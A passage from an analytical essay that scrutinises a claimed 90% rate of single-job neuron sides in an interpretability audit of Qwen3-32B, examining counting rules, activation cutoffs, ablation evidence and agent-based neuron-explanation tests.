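The side is the more useful unit for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, because each neuron involved fired on only one side of zero at each token. The audit doesn't answer whether a network devotes each neuron to one thing, which is a question about whole neurons. Anyone who checks the 90% estimate also has to judge sides rather than whole neurons. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the claim in late November 2026. If such a study gave each neuron a single label and only half of the labels fit, Cammarata's estimate could still be correct.

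## What counts as one job

A side fires on many different tokens, so an auditor who counts its jobs has to decide which firings belong together. A job is the pattern or function that explains when one side of a neuron fires and what its firing does. The two parts of this definition can give different counts. A side might fire in two unrelated kinds of text and have the same effect in both, or fire in one kind of text and have effects that vary with the context. Cammarata gives no rule for deciding what counts as one job, either in the sentence where he reports the result or in its footnote.

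### Topic, effect and role

The simplest test is whether the texts that make a side fire share a topic or pattern. An auditor needs only a list of passages with the firing tokens marked. Olah and colleagues judged the cat-and-car neuron in much the same way, using pictures instead of text.

An auditor could instead judge a side by its effect on the output. A side can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so the test is whether that vector has one meaning. A vector that raised the model's scores for both "John" and "Tuesday", for example, would have two. Shone and Dunlap looked for mixtures of this kind and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than sides, it can't confirm the audit's 2 to 4%.

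Even a single vector can have several effects, because later layers may respond to it differently at different strengths. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so the experiment shows that it is possible but doesn't show that ordinary neurons do it often.

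The third option is to look at a side's role in a circuit: which earlier parts of the network make it fire and which later parts use its output. Tigges and colleagues put this first and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They argue that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what you count as a single concept. They cite a 1985 paper by the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued that similarity alone doesn't explain why people group things into one category.

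*DUNE* (2026) turns the idea of a role into a counting rule. For each strong firing of a unit, the method calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed. It scales each list of contributions to the same overall magnitude, so that only the pattern matters, and then groups similar lists. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, the firings should fall into three groups. The rule assumes that different concepts reach the unit by different routes, which is plausible, but different routes don't necessarily mean different jobs. The English word "dog" and the French "chien" might reach a neuron by different routes, and few people would say that a neuron for dogs in both languages had two jobs.

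Roles are also hard to measure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested two standard ways of removing a neuron's contribution: setting its activation to zero and replacing it with the activation from a different text. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The study also found that other sets of neurons could often serve the same function when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less often when it was high. A neuron's role in a circuit may therefore depend on the prompt and on the researcher's method.

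Some definitions require more than one of these conditions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a neuron for "blue". It activates strongly on the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere, and changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. This definition combines topic and effect, so fewer sides would meet it than would meet either condition alone.

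### Four neurons that are hard to count

The disagreement is clearest for the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. The neuron has two jobs if judged by topic but only one if judged by effect. The answer is mixed if it is judged by role, because different earlier neurons probably recognise the two contexts but later layers receive the same signal. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. An auditor who relied on that description would miss the one thing the two uses have in common.

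Cammarata's Titanic neuron caused trouble for a similar reason, since its apparently unrelated firings often predicted the word "boat". The texts before those firings may have had little in common with the Titanic or with each other, but the connection is obvious if the auditor also considers the next word. The neuron can respond only to earlier text, but "boat is likely next" may be a much shorter description than a list of all the contexts that make "boat" likely.

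Another of Goodfire's cases is a "comma neuron" that turned out to track Colorado. An auditor who looked only at the tokens where it fired might conclude that its job was to do with punctuation. One who also read the surrounding words might see the connection to Colorado, since "Colorado" is a likely next word after a comma that follows "Boulder", for instance. Both would correctly count one job, but the first would mislabel it.

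The fourth neuron started by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A strict auditor might count two or three jobs, because "Riyadh" and a phrase about home repairs have no topic in common. A more lenient auditor would count one main job with two offshoots, because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". The case for one job is weaker when judged by the neuron's effect, because a push towards words about tools and shelves would be useful after "diy" or "do it yourself" but useless in the middle of "Riyadh".

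The table gives the likely counts. Shone and Dunlap's work supports the first two entries for the John neuron. The other entries are inferences from short descriptions of the neurons.

| Neuron | By topic | By effect | By role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 2 | 1 | probably 2 routes in, 1 use |
| Titanic and "boat" | several, or 1 if the next word counts | 1, if firing favours words about ships | probably several routes in, 1 use |
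| Comma and Colorado | 1, but possibly the wrong one | 1, if firing favours "Colorado" | probably 1 |
| "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | 1 with offshoots, or up to 3 | possibly 2 | probably at least 2 routes in |

Cammarata's handling of the Titanic neuron suggests that he favors any reading that makes sense of the firings, including one that depends on the next word. This is reasonable for someone trying to understand a neuron, but it affects a count. If an auditor accepts a shared topic, a shared effect or a shared role, more sides will count as having one job than if the auditor accepts only one of these.

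### Offshoots and recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern, then starts to respond to a related pattern, and later to patterns related to that one. Cammarata compares this to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. An offshoot is a smaller use that grew out of the neuron's main job.

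Leiphone describes a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers. It extends to yellow things because the flowers are yellow, and to ball-like things because the flowers are round. It also extends to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. The steps in between explain the result, but someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might think the network had combined them at random.

Under recursive generalization, each new use of a neuron has to start from an existing one, so knowing that a neuron responds to rapeseed would considerably narrow down its other uses. If superposition had packed features together arbitrarily, we could infer almost nothing about those uses from the rapeseed response.

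The uses at the ends of two branches can still be unrelated. "iy" is related to "diy", and "diy" is related to "do it yourself", but it doesn't follow that "iy" is related to "do it yourself". Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a neuron and still put it in different categories, if one compares each offshoot with its parent and finds a connection every time, while the other compares all the uses with each other and finds pairs that have nothing in common.

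Recursive generalization is more than an excuse for such pairs because it predicts the order in which a neuron's responses develop during training. The neuron should respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself". The explanation would be wrong if the neuron responded to "do it yourself" first, if it began responding to all three at once, or if a neuron for rapeseed began responding to tax law without any intermediate steps.

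Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, written before Cammarata had watched neurons grow over training. Cammarata has since watched them and reports that the pattern has held up everywhere. In one test, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, which produces messy neurons in its deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons that turned up. Cammarata found that they were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory". Choosing the least legible neurons makes this a harder test than choosing typical ones. But someone still had to judge what was adjacent, and a fair comparison would also need to show how often a randomly chosen pattern would have looked adjacent.

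Watching a neuron grow requires copies of the model saved during training. Cammarata could save them when training image models, but a download of the finished Qwen3-32B doesn't include them. With the finished model alone, an auditor can see that two uses look related, but can't check that one grew out of the other.

### Could any neuron fail the test?

The most serious objection to the 90% is that a sufficiently clever auditor could find one job for almost anything. It has four steps:

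1. Any set of texts has something in common if the description can be as abstract as the auditor likes.
2. An auditor who suspects that a side has one job will keep looking for a connection, and will stop after finding one.
3. If no rule says how strained a connection can be, this search will nearly always succeed.
4. An auditor could therefore report about 90% even for sides that were arbitrary mixtures, so the figure is no evidence that they aren't.

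A chain of associations can indeed link almost any two topics, and recursive generalization allows chains. Password crackers lead to secrets, secrets to confession, confession to priests, and priests to the Gospels. Each link is reasonable, but the chain has nothing to do with why the John neuron fires on both password crackers and the Gospels. Cammarata reports that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related on a closer look. This doesn't help much here, because one would expect it if the neurons were clean, but also if persistent people could relate anything to anything.

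The problem gets worse if we allow concepts that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts machine-specific concepts as well as human ones, and describes neurons as responding to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective". A network may well have machine-specific concepts, but if an auditor could always use an unknown one to explain a neuron's responses, no neuron would ever count as a mixture.

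A description also has to work on texts that the auditor hasn't seen. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of models built to be easier to interpret, a language model reads passages that make a neuron fire strongly and writes a description. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages, 10 that make the neuron fire and 10 that don't. If the description were no help, the model would be guessing, and it would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. The chain from passwords to priests would do badly, because it gives no reason to think the neuron won't fire on a text about bank secrecy.

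A vague description can pass if the silent passages are too easy. "Places in America" would separate texts about Colorado from recipes and computer code, but not from near misses such as texts about Utah. Near misses also expose descriptions that pick out the wrong feature, such as "fires on commas", because most commas have nothing to do with Colorado.

Even testing near misses doesn't rule out a description that is just a list. "Password crackers or Gospel authors" might predict a neuron's firings very well and still describe an arbitrary mixture, so accurate prediction doesn't show that a description names one job instead of two. An auditor also has to test cases that the single description covers and the list does not. If the John neuron's job is to add "John", it should also fire when the next word is John for some other reason, as in a question about who sang "Imagine" or which English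 king sealed Magna Carta. If it doesn't fire on such questions, the list is the better description. It might not fire on all of them, since other neurons can also add "John", but it should fire on them more often than on questions with other answers.

The same test works for the "iy" neuron and would also help settle what the parent pattern is. Leiphone calls "iy" a sound, while Cammarata writes only the two letters. If the neuron detects the letters, it should fire on "Riyadh" but not on words that only sound similar.

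Another check is to compare real neurons with random directions, which are made by combining a layer's neurons with random weights. If networks devote individual neurons to particular jobs, random directions should be harder to describe. Auditors should judge both without knowing which is which. Suppose they found one job for 90% of real sides and 20% of random directions. The objection that auditors invent connections would then be weak, because they would have had the same freedom to do so in both cases. If they instead found one job for 80% of random directions, most of the 90% would reflect lenient judging. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of another model.

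These checks would answer the objection, but the audit has to include all of them. The objection still applies if one person reads the passages and decides afterwards whether they are related, with no new texts and no comparison.

### NeuronScope's count

In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues found far more than one use per neuron. They started from the view that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and that giving such a neuron a single description makes the description vague. They built a system that splits a neuron's behaviour into parts and describes each separately.

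They studied 2,400 neurons from three small open-weight models, taking the 200 that fired most often in each of four layers per model. For each neuron, they collected the passages with the highest activations from a set of chatbot conversations and a set of web pages. Because they used only the highest activations, the count covers roughly one side of each neuron, which makes it easier to compare with the audit.

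GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote broad explanations of the passages that kept every plausible cue. It then split these into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". Another model converted each condition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped conditions with similar lists. The number of groups is the neuron's count. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote one explanation from each group. The rewritten explanations predicted activations better, but the counts stayed the same.

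| Model | Layers | Average groups per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 |

The audit's percentages work out to 104 main jobs for every 97 sides the auditors understand, or about 1.07 per side. Liu and colleagues found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Qwen3-4B, which is from the same family as the audited model.

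Their examples suggest that much of this gap comes from the counting rule. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to US cities such as Corvallis, Fort Collins, Pullman and Stillwater (all college towns), often in connection with a university. Liu and colleagues' system gave the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. Rolla, Missouri, is also a college town, so each description is a special case of the next, and Cammarata would presumably count all three as one job.

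Another neuron's three groups were familiar words with altered spellings, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. "Odd spelling" describes all three. Liu and colleagues regard such groups as evidence of polysemanticity because they are well separated, but well-separated groups can still be closely related.

The method could also raise the count. It groups pieces of GPT-4o's explanations, not the passages themselves, so a wordier explanation can produce more groups. For one neuron, the explanations mentioned "empty or oddly placed" double curly brackets. Liu and colleagues' examples mark the firing tokens with double curly brackets, so this group probably describes those markings rather than the text. One of the original explanations for the same neuron was entirely about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions it.

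The instructions to GPT-4o also matter, because they require a description to depend only on words before the firing token. The same restriction caused the tool's error with the Titanic neuron. It rules out "fires when 'boat' is about to come next" and encourages a list of the different contexts in which that happens.

The clustering program may also have been unable to return a count of one. Liu and colleagues used HDBSCAN, whose standard software never produces a single group unless the user changes a setting. They list a minimum group size of two and no other settings. If they kept the default, each neuron would have no groups or at least two, and the averages for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B would be close to the minimum for a neuron with any groups.

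The choice of neurons might also raise the count, because a neuron that fires unusually often may have a broader job than most. Every group counts equally, however rare its firings are. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "Tornado". In an unweighted count, this neuron would have two uses, but an auditor looking for its main job could reasonably count one.

The counting rule doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B had about twice as many groups as the other two models, since the procedure was the same for all three. Either its neurons are more varied or something about its passages led GPT-4o to write longer explanations. The group count also doesn't show how many neurons combine unrelated uses, because the procedure doesn't test whether a neuron's groups are related. Five versions of "college town" and five unrelated topics would both count as five groups.

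Liu and colleagues' data could be used to test whether a neuron's groups amount to one job. Judges could see either all the groups for one neuron or a set mixed from different neurons, without knowing which, and decide whether a single short description covers them. If they found one for most real neurons and few of the mixed sets, NeuronScope's five groups and Cammarata's one main job would be two ways of counting the same thing. If they found one equally often for both, the groups would be unrelated or the judges too generous, and either would cast doubt on the 90% figure.

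Other neurons may also help explain why several uses in one neuron do little harm. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a polysemantic neuron's strong activations tend to split into coherent groups, and proposes that a few other neurons firing at the same time identify each group. Later layers could then respond differently to each use, even when the uses are unrelated. The neuron would be readable in context, but it would still have more than one job.

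## Which activations count: strong and weak firings

The number of jobs an auditor finds on a side also depends on how many of its firings the auditor reads. Cammarata gives the example of a Donald Trump neuron that fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. An auditor who reads only the strongest firings will record one job, while one who also reads the weaker firings might record one job with offshoots or two related jobs. Similarly, the Titanic neuron fires weakly on stories about voyages in general, and on steam engines and other technology of the period.

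Weaker firings mostly add related uses, so the share of sides with one job should fall as the cutoff drops. Cammarata doesn't state the cutoff behind the 90% figure, either alongside the figure or in its footnote.

### Percentiles and fractions of the maximum

The footnote mentions two kinds of cutoff. A percentile cutoff keeps a fixed share of a neuron's activations, such as the highest 20%. A fraction-of-the-maximum cutoff keeps every activation that is at least a set fraction of the strongest one, such as half. The table applies both to ten invented activations of a Trump neuron.

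| Subject of the text | Activation | In the highest 20% | At least half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, in a news report | 10 | yes | yes |
| Trump, in a court filing | 9 | yes | yes |
| Trump, in a joke | 8 | no | yes |
| Trump Tower | 6 | no | yes |
| A MAGA hat | 4 | no | no |
| A relative of Trump | 3 | no | no |
| A former adviser to Trump | 2 | no | no |
| An earlier president | 1 | no | no |
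| A baseball cap | 0.5 | no | no |
| A soup recipe | 0.1 | no | no |

The percentile cutoff keeps two texts and the fraction cutoff keeps four, and the side has a single job under either. Lowering the fraction from a half to a fifth adds the hat, the relative and the adviser as offshoots. Lowering it to a twentieth also adds the baseball cap, and a strict auditor might then call the side a mixture.

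Both cutoffs depend on which texts the auditor collected. If the strongest activation were 20 instead of 10, the highest 20% would still be the same two texts, but half the maximum would now be 10, and only one text would reach it. If the strongest activation stayed at 10 and the auditor added ten more soup recipes with activations near zero, the same four texts would still reach half the maximum, but the highest 20% would grow from two texts to four.

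The recipe problem is severe for neurons with rare subjects. Suppose a neuron responds to Trump, who comes up on 200 tokens in a million. The highest 3% of its activations covers 30,000 tokens, and at least 29,800 of them have nothing to do with Trump. If 50,000 of the million tokens are commas, a comma neuron's highest 3% could be all commas. At the same percentile, the Trump neuron would look like a mixture and the comma neuron would not, even if each responded to only one thing.

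Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's own sparsity and activation range, is "somewhat against" standardising across neurons, and suspects that percentiles are popular because they are easier to think about. This approach seems right for studying one neuron, but it is harder to defend for a percentage meant to describe millions of sides, because an auditor who sets a separate cutoff for each side can stop reading just before the unrelated texts begin.

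The maximum also depends on which texts are tested. Tigges and colleagues gave a model descriptions of neurons and had it write passages that made those neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and wants tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model must infer from the prompt. Texts like these could change both the highest activation and the percentiles, and could also make a side fire for reasons that never show up in ordinary web pages.

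### Why weak firings could matter

The audit leaves out weak firings on the premise that they matter little to the model. If they do matter, the audit describes only the part of each neuron that is easy to interpret and misses much of what the neuron does.

Weak firings far outnumber strong ones, so the premise isn't obviously true. Each firing adds a vector to the residual stream. When n vectors of length s point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of about s × √n. So 100 strong firings of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 10, and so do 10,000 weak firings of length 0.1. If each weak vector also had a component of just 0.01 in some common direction, those components alone would add up to a length of 100.

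In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 paper on image models, Oikarinen and Weng criticised the habit of explaining neurons by their very highest activations. They found that the highest range accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different and can't be reliably predicted from the high ones. They proposed describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts.

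This may be compatible with what Tigges and colleagues found in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though it sounds like the opposite. They found that most of a neuron's influence lies above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. An auditor who looks at the 20 images out of 50,000 that excite a neuron most sees 0.04% of its activations. The two ranges in the Qwen model cover 6%, 150 times as much. The strongest firings can have a small total effect because there are so few of them, while the top few percent still account for most of the neuron's influence.

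The finding about the 97th percentile is therefore little reassurance for an auditor who reads only the 20 strongest passages for each side. A side's top 20 passages might all be about Trump, while most of its influence comes from thousands of somewhat weaker firings that nobody read.

### What happened when Goodfire removed the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested the premise more directly by ablation in the same model. According to inneratom-ai, the procedure keeps the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token, sets the others to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The model is a mixture of experts, so in each layer a component called the router first chooses a few experts for each token, which have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the strongest 320 and removing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%.

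If the loss were 2.0 at first, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model gives to the correct next token would fall from a typical 13.5% to 12.8%. Switching off more than nine in ten activations raises the loss only slightly, which is good evidence that most activations in these experts contribute little to ordinary prediction.

However, the ablation compares different neurons on the same token, while an auditor compares one neuron's activations on different tokens. If a neuron never exceeds 1 in a layer where at least 320 others always exceed 2, the ablation would switch it off on every token, including those where it fires most strongly. An auditor would read exactly those tokens and call them strong firings. The finding about the 97th and 3rd percentiles is closer to what the audit needs, since it concerns where in its own range a neuron has influence.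 But "most" of the influence could mean 95% or 55%, which would leave either 5% or 45% for the firings in between.

A small rise in average loss can also come from severe damage to a few predictions. If all tokens started with the same loss, doubling it on only one token in 34 would raise the average by about 2.9%. In a long calculation, one badly damaged step can spoil the answer even if the model predicts the surrounding words as well as before.

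Tigges and colleagues title one section "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that removing weak activations damaged the model's reasoning and that bringing back the double-negative ones repaired at least some of the damage. An activation is double-negative when the neuron's gate and up readings are both negative.

This is plausible because activations with a negative gate are nearly always weak, so a cutoff based on strength will remove nearly all the double-negative ones, whatever they do. If reasoning does depend on them, strength is a poor guide to importance for this kind of activation. This exception would be a problem for the audit because double-negative activations share a side with strong activations from nearly the opposite context, so they are the weak activations most likely to add a seemingly unrelated use to that side.

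### The same budget in 23 models

All of these ablation results come from one model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai ran the reverse experiment on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to stay within it.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other families too:

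| Dense family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For explaining a model's prediction on one token, what matters is the number of neurons needed, which grows with model size. The share matters more for an audit of individual neurons, because it is also the fraction of tokens on which the average neuron is needed. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on the average token, so its average neuron is needed on about one token in five, compared with more than one in three in the smallest model. Larger models look better for the audit by this measure, but one token in five is still far more than the few percent that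 auditors usually think of as strong.

inneratom-ai also dispute the count for the model that Goodfire tested. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's experiment left it untouched. Its neurons were therefore all still on, but they were missing from the 7.8% that the experiment counted as kept. Including them raises the share to about 18%. This fits a shared expert with roughly 510 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 510) / (4,096 + 510) is about 18%.

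Many of the shared expert's activations are presumably weak too, so leaving it alone keeps more of them than necessary. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model could stay within the same budget with 12% of them, about one and a half times Goodfire's 7.8%. Most activations are still dispensable, but 12% is the better figure for comparing this model with a dense one, because a dense model has no separate part to leave out of the count.

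### Does routing make neurons look cleaner?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If a neuron would respond to many kinds of word but the router sends its expert only numbers, all of its strongest firings will be on numbers. It will look like a number neuron, even though the selectivity comes from the router.

inneratom-ai found signs of this. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations landed on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers then replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. Much of their apparent cleanness in those two models therefore came from the sorting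 of tokens.

They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and they warn against assuming it would give the same result, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. Routing can't have inflated the 90% figure, since every neuron in a dense model like Qwen3-32B processes every token. But routing does weaken the case for applying the ablation result to a dense model.

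### Smaller sets of neurons for single tasks

The neuron counts for dense models are large partly because the test is hard. Keeping the loss low on ordinary text requires everything the model has learned about grammar, facts and style, often on the same token. A single narrow task may need far fewer neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how the dense model Llama 3.1 8B selects singular or plural verbs. After "The parents", the model should rank "are" above "is". Some of the sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for one verb over the other, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons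 were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and switching off those 200 almost abolished it.

This shows that a dense model can rely on very few neurons for a particular choice, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret them. It is weaker evidence that weak firings don't matter. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the verb, so a weakly firing neuron with a large effect could be among the 200. They also set each of the other neurons to its average activation rather than to zero, which preserves any steady background contribution that later layers rely on. They note that zeros can put a model in a state it never normally encounters. Some of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model seemed to need may therefore have only supplied a constant.

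Facts seem to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the few strongest neurons behind an answer often won't explain why the model is so sure of it. But they also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is an important point in the audit's favour, because even if the model needs many smaller contributions, they may all be readable.

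### Where this leaves Qwen3-32B

Neither Goodfire's ablation nor the inneratom study tested Qwen3-32B. The largest dense Qwen3 model in the inneratom study, with 14 billion parameters, needed about 187,000 neurons per token. If the number keeps rising with size, Qwen3-32B needs more than that, or over 11% of its 1.64 million neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model is closer in size, with about 1.33 million neurons, and needed 21.5% of them. At the same share, Qwen3-32B would need about 352,000 neurons per token.

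Suppose the auditors had read every firing above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. That is 6% of all activations, or an average of about 98,000 per token across the model. Even if the model needed all of them, they would make up about half of the lower estimate of the number needed and just over a quarter of the higher one. The true gap could be smaller, because keeping the strongest neurons is a crude way to choose the important ones, and because replacing the others with averages instead of zeros would probably do less damage. It could be larger if the auditors read only a handful of the strongest passages for each side.

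So the premise is less well supported for Qwen3-32B than the 92.2% result suggests. The audit's findings could still hold if the middling firings mostly stem from the neuron's main function, as Cammarata reports for the Trump and Titanic neurons. They would be in doubt if the middling firings differed from the strong ones as much as Oikarinen and Weng found in image models.

Goodfire could find out by running the audit on Qwen3-32B at several cutoffs. For each cutoff, the auditors would report the share of sides with one main job and the rise in loss when the model keeps only the firings above that cutoff. If 90% of sides still had one main job at a cutoff where the loss rose by only 3%, the 90% figure would describe nearly everything these neurons contribute to ordinary prediction. But if the 90% figure held only at cutoffs high enough to at least double the loss, most of the model's ability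 would depend on firings the auditors had never read.

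## How the sides were judged

Cammarata published the 90% figure without written rules for judging how many jobs a side's firings show. He also doesn't say there whether people or AI agents did the judging, whether two judges ever rated the same side, or how often they disagreed.

In the footnote, Cammarata writes that "we" looked in depth at the "unrelated jobs" that a tool had listed for the Titanic neuron. This suggests that software gave first verdicts and that people or agents reviewed some of them, but Cammarata doesn't say that this tool produced the audit's figures.

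Press accounts describe a much fuller procedure that used AI agents. It is the best available guide to how Cammarata's team studied neurons, and the audit may well have used it, although none of the accounts mentions its use in the audit.

### What the agents did

In 2023, according to DeepTech, GPT-4 explained neurons mainly by summarising the passages that made them fire. The newer agents are language models that carry out a whole investigation:

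1. An agent looks at the neuron's activations on many texts.
2. It proposes a job that would explain them.
3. It inspects the neuron's connections to earlier and later parts of the network.
4. It designs new experiments to test the proposal.
5. If the proposal doesn't explain everything, the agent can look for counterexamples, which help the researchers revise it.

The comma neuron that tracked Colorado shows how this could help. An agent that saw only the firing tokens might propose "commas". In the third step, it might find that the neurons feeding this one respond to Boulder and Denver. It could then write a sentence about French cooking with plenty of commas, see that the neuron stays quiet, and change the label. (DeepTech doesn't describe an investigation of this neuron, so these steps are only an illustration.)

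Leiphone describes a case from the image model InceptionV1. Agents traced how signals flowed through a circuit that seemed to hide a car detector among dog neurons, and cut connections to see what changed. Cammarata's team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. The agents had much more evidence than a list of pictures, but it comes from one circuit in an image model.

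DeepTech reports that agents examined as many as 100,000 attribution graphs for language models. An attribution graph maps how much each part of a network contributed to a particular output, and through which other parts. Cammarata expects this work to get easier because researchers can use the neurons they already understand to work out the rest.

Most sciences progress by building on earlier findings, but using earlier labels to interpret new neurons makes the verdicts depend on each other. If an agent infers what a neuron does from five neighbours, and each neighbour's label has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. A wrong label can also make a false explanation look better supported, since an agent that believes a neighbour detects ships is more likely to see ships in the next neuron.

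### The blind test

An agent that has read a neuron's firings can always write a description that fits them. To test whether a description contains real information, Cammarata's team gave it to a second agent that had no access to the neuron's weights or activations. According to DeepTech, the second agent had to write new text that would make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. In some experiments, its text activated the neuron more strongly than any real passage in the researchers' corpus.

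This is a demanding test of whether a description identifies something that excites the neuron. A label like "technical language" would give the second agent little guidance. Shone and Dunlap mention an older problem, that explanations of a neuron can change with the dataset researchers use. Using new text also helps with this.

But the second agent needs only one way to make the neuron fire. If a neuron responds to both Trump and tax law, the agent can write a record-breaking passage from a description that mentions only Trump. The test therefore can't show that a side responds to only one kind of thing, and an audit that relied on it alone would count this mixture as clean.

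### The test on 200 random neurons

A second experiment also tested text that should not activate a neuron strongly. For 200 randomly drawn neurons, agents used existing explanations to write positive examples, which were supposed to make the neuron fire, and near misses, which were close in meaning but were supposed to have little effect. DeepTech reports that 76% of the positive examples produced strong activations, compared with 11% of the near misses.

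The gap is large, and near misses are harder to get right than random text, so these explanations captured a lot about when the neurons fire.

The quality of the result depends on three details that DeepTech doesn't give. One is which language model the test used. It may have been Qwen3-32B or another model.

The number of explanations behind the percentages is also unclear. DeepTech says the 76% applies to the "positive explanations" that could be evaluated, but doesn't say how many of the 200 neurons had one or why the others couldn't be evaluated. If each neuron had the same number of examples and the missing explanations counted as failures, the success rate would be 72% with 190 usable explanations, 57% with 150 and 38% with 100. The phrase "positive explanations" is ambiguous and might mean explanations of the neurons' positive sides, in which case the test skipped the negative sides.

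The 76% could be meaningless if the threshold for a strong activation is too low. Suppose each text has 50 tokens and counts as a success if the neuron's activation on any of them exceeds its 97th percentile. If activations on different tokens were independent, 78% of random texts would succeed.

The near misses are a partial check on this. They should fire the neuron at least as often as random text does, but only 11% of them did. Under the same assumptions, a rate that low would require a threshold that only about one token in 430 exceeds. Real firings tend to come in clusters, so the true threshold could be lower, but is unlikely to be so low that almost any text could pass it.

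The two percentages reveal different mistakes. The table shows how three faulty descriptions would score. The first two describe a neuron that responds only to Trump.

| Fault in the description | Positive examples | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad: "American conservatives" | Many fail, such as a text about Ronald Reagan | Mostly stay quiet |
| Too narrow: "Trump in court" | Mostly fire | Many fire, such as a text about a Trump rally |
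| Leaves out an unrelated second job | Mostly fire | Mostly stay quiet |

The last row is the problem with using this test to support the 90%. The agents write both kinds of text from the explanation, so they never check whether the neuron fires on kinds of text the explanation doesn't mention. DeepTech also warns that an explanation can predict many new examples correctly without covering everything the neuron does. To find what the explanation leaves out, the researchers would need to take a random sample of the neuron's actual firings and check how many the explanation accounts for.

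It would also help to know how the failures were distributed. The explanations might have worked every time for 76% of the neurons and never for the rest, or each explanation might have worked about three times in four. The first pattern would cast some doubt on the audit's findings, because it's hard to be confident that a side has one main job if the best description of that job never makes the neuron fire. The second would fit the findings better, because a neuron can have a single job that is hard to describe exactly.

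### The two ratings from 2023

Cammarata compares the 90% with two much lower results, 1.7% and a median score of 0 out of 14. Both come from studies of a different question.

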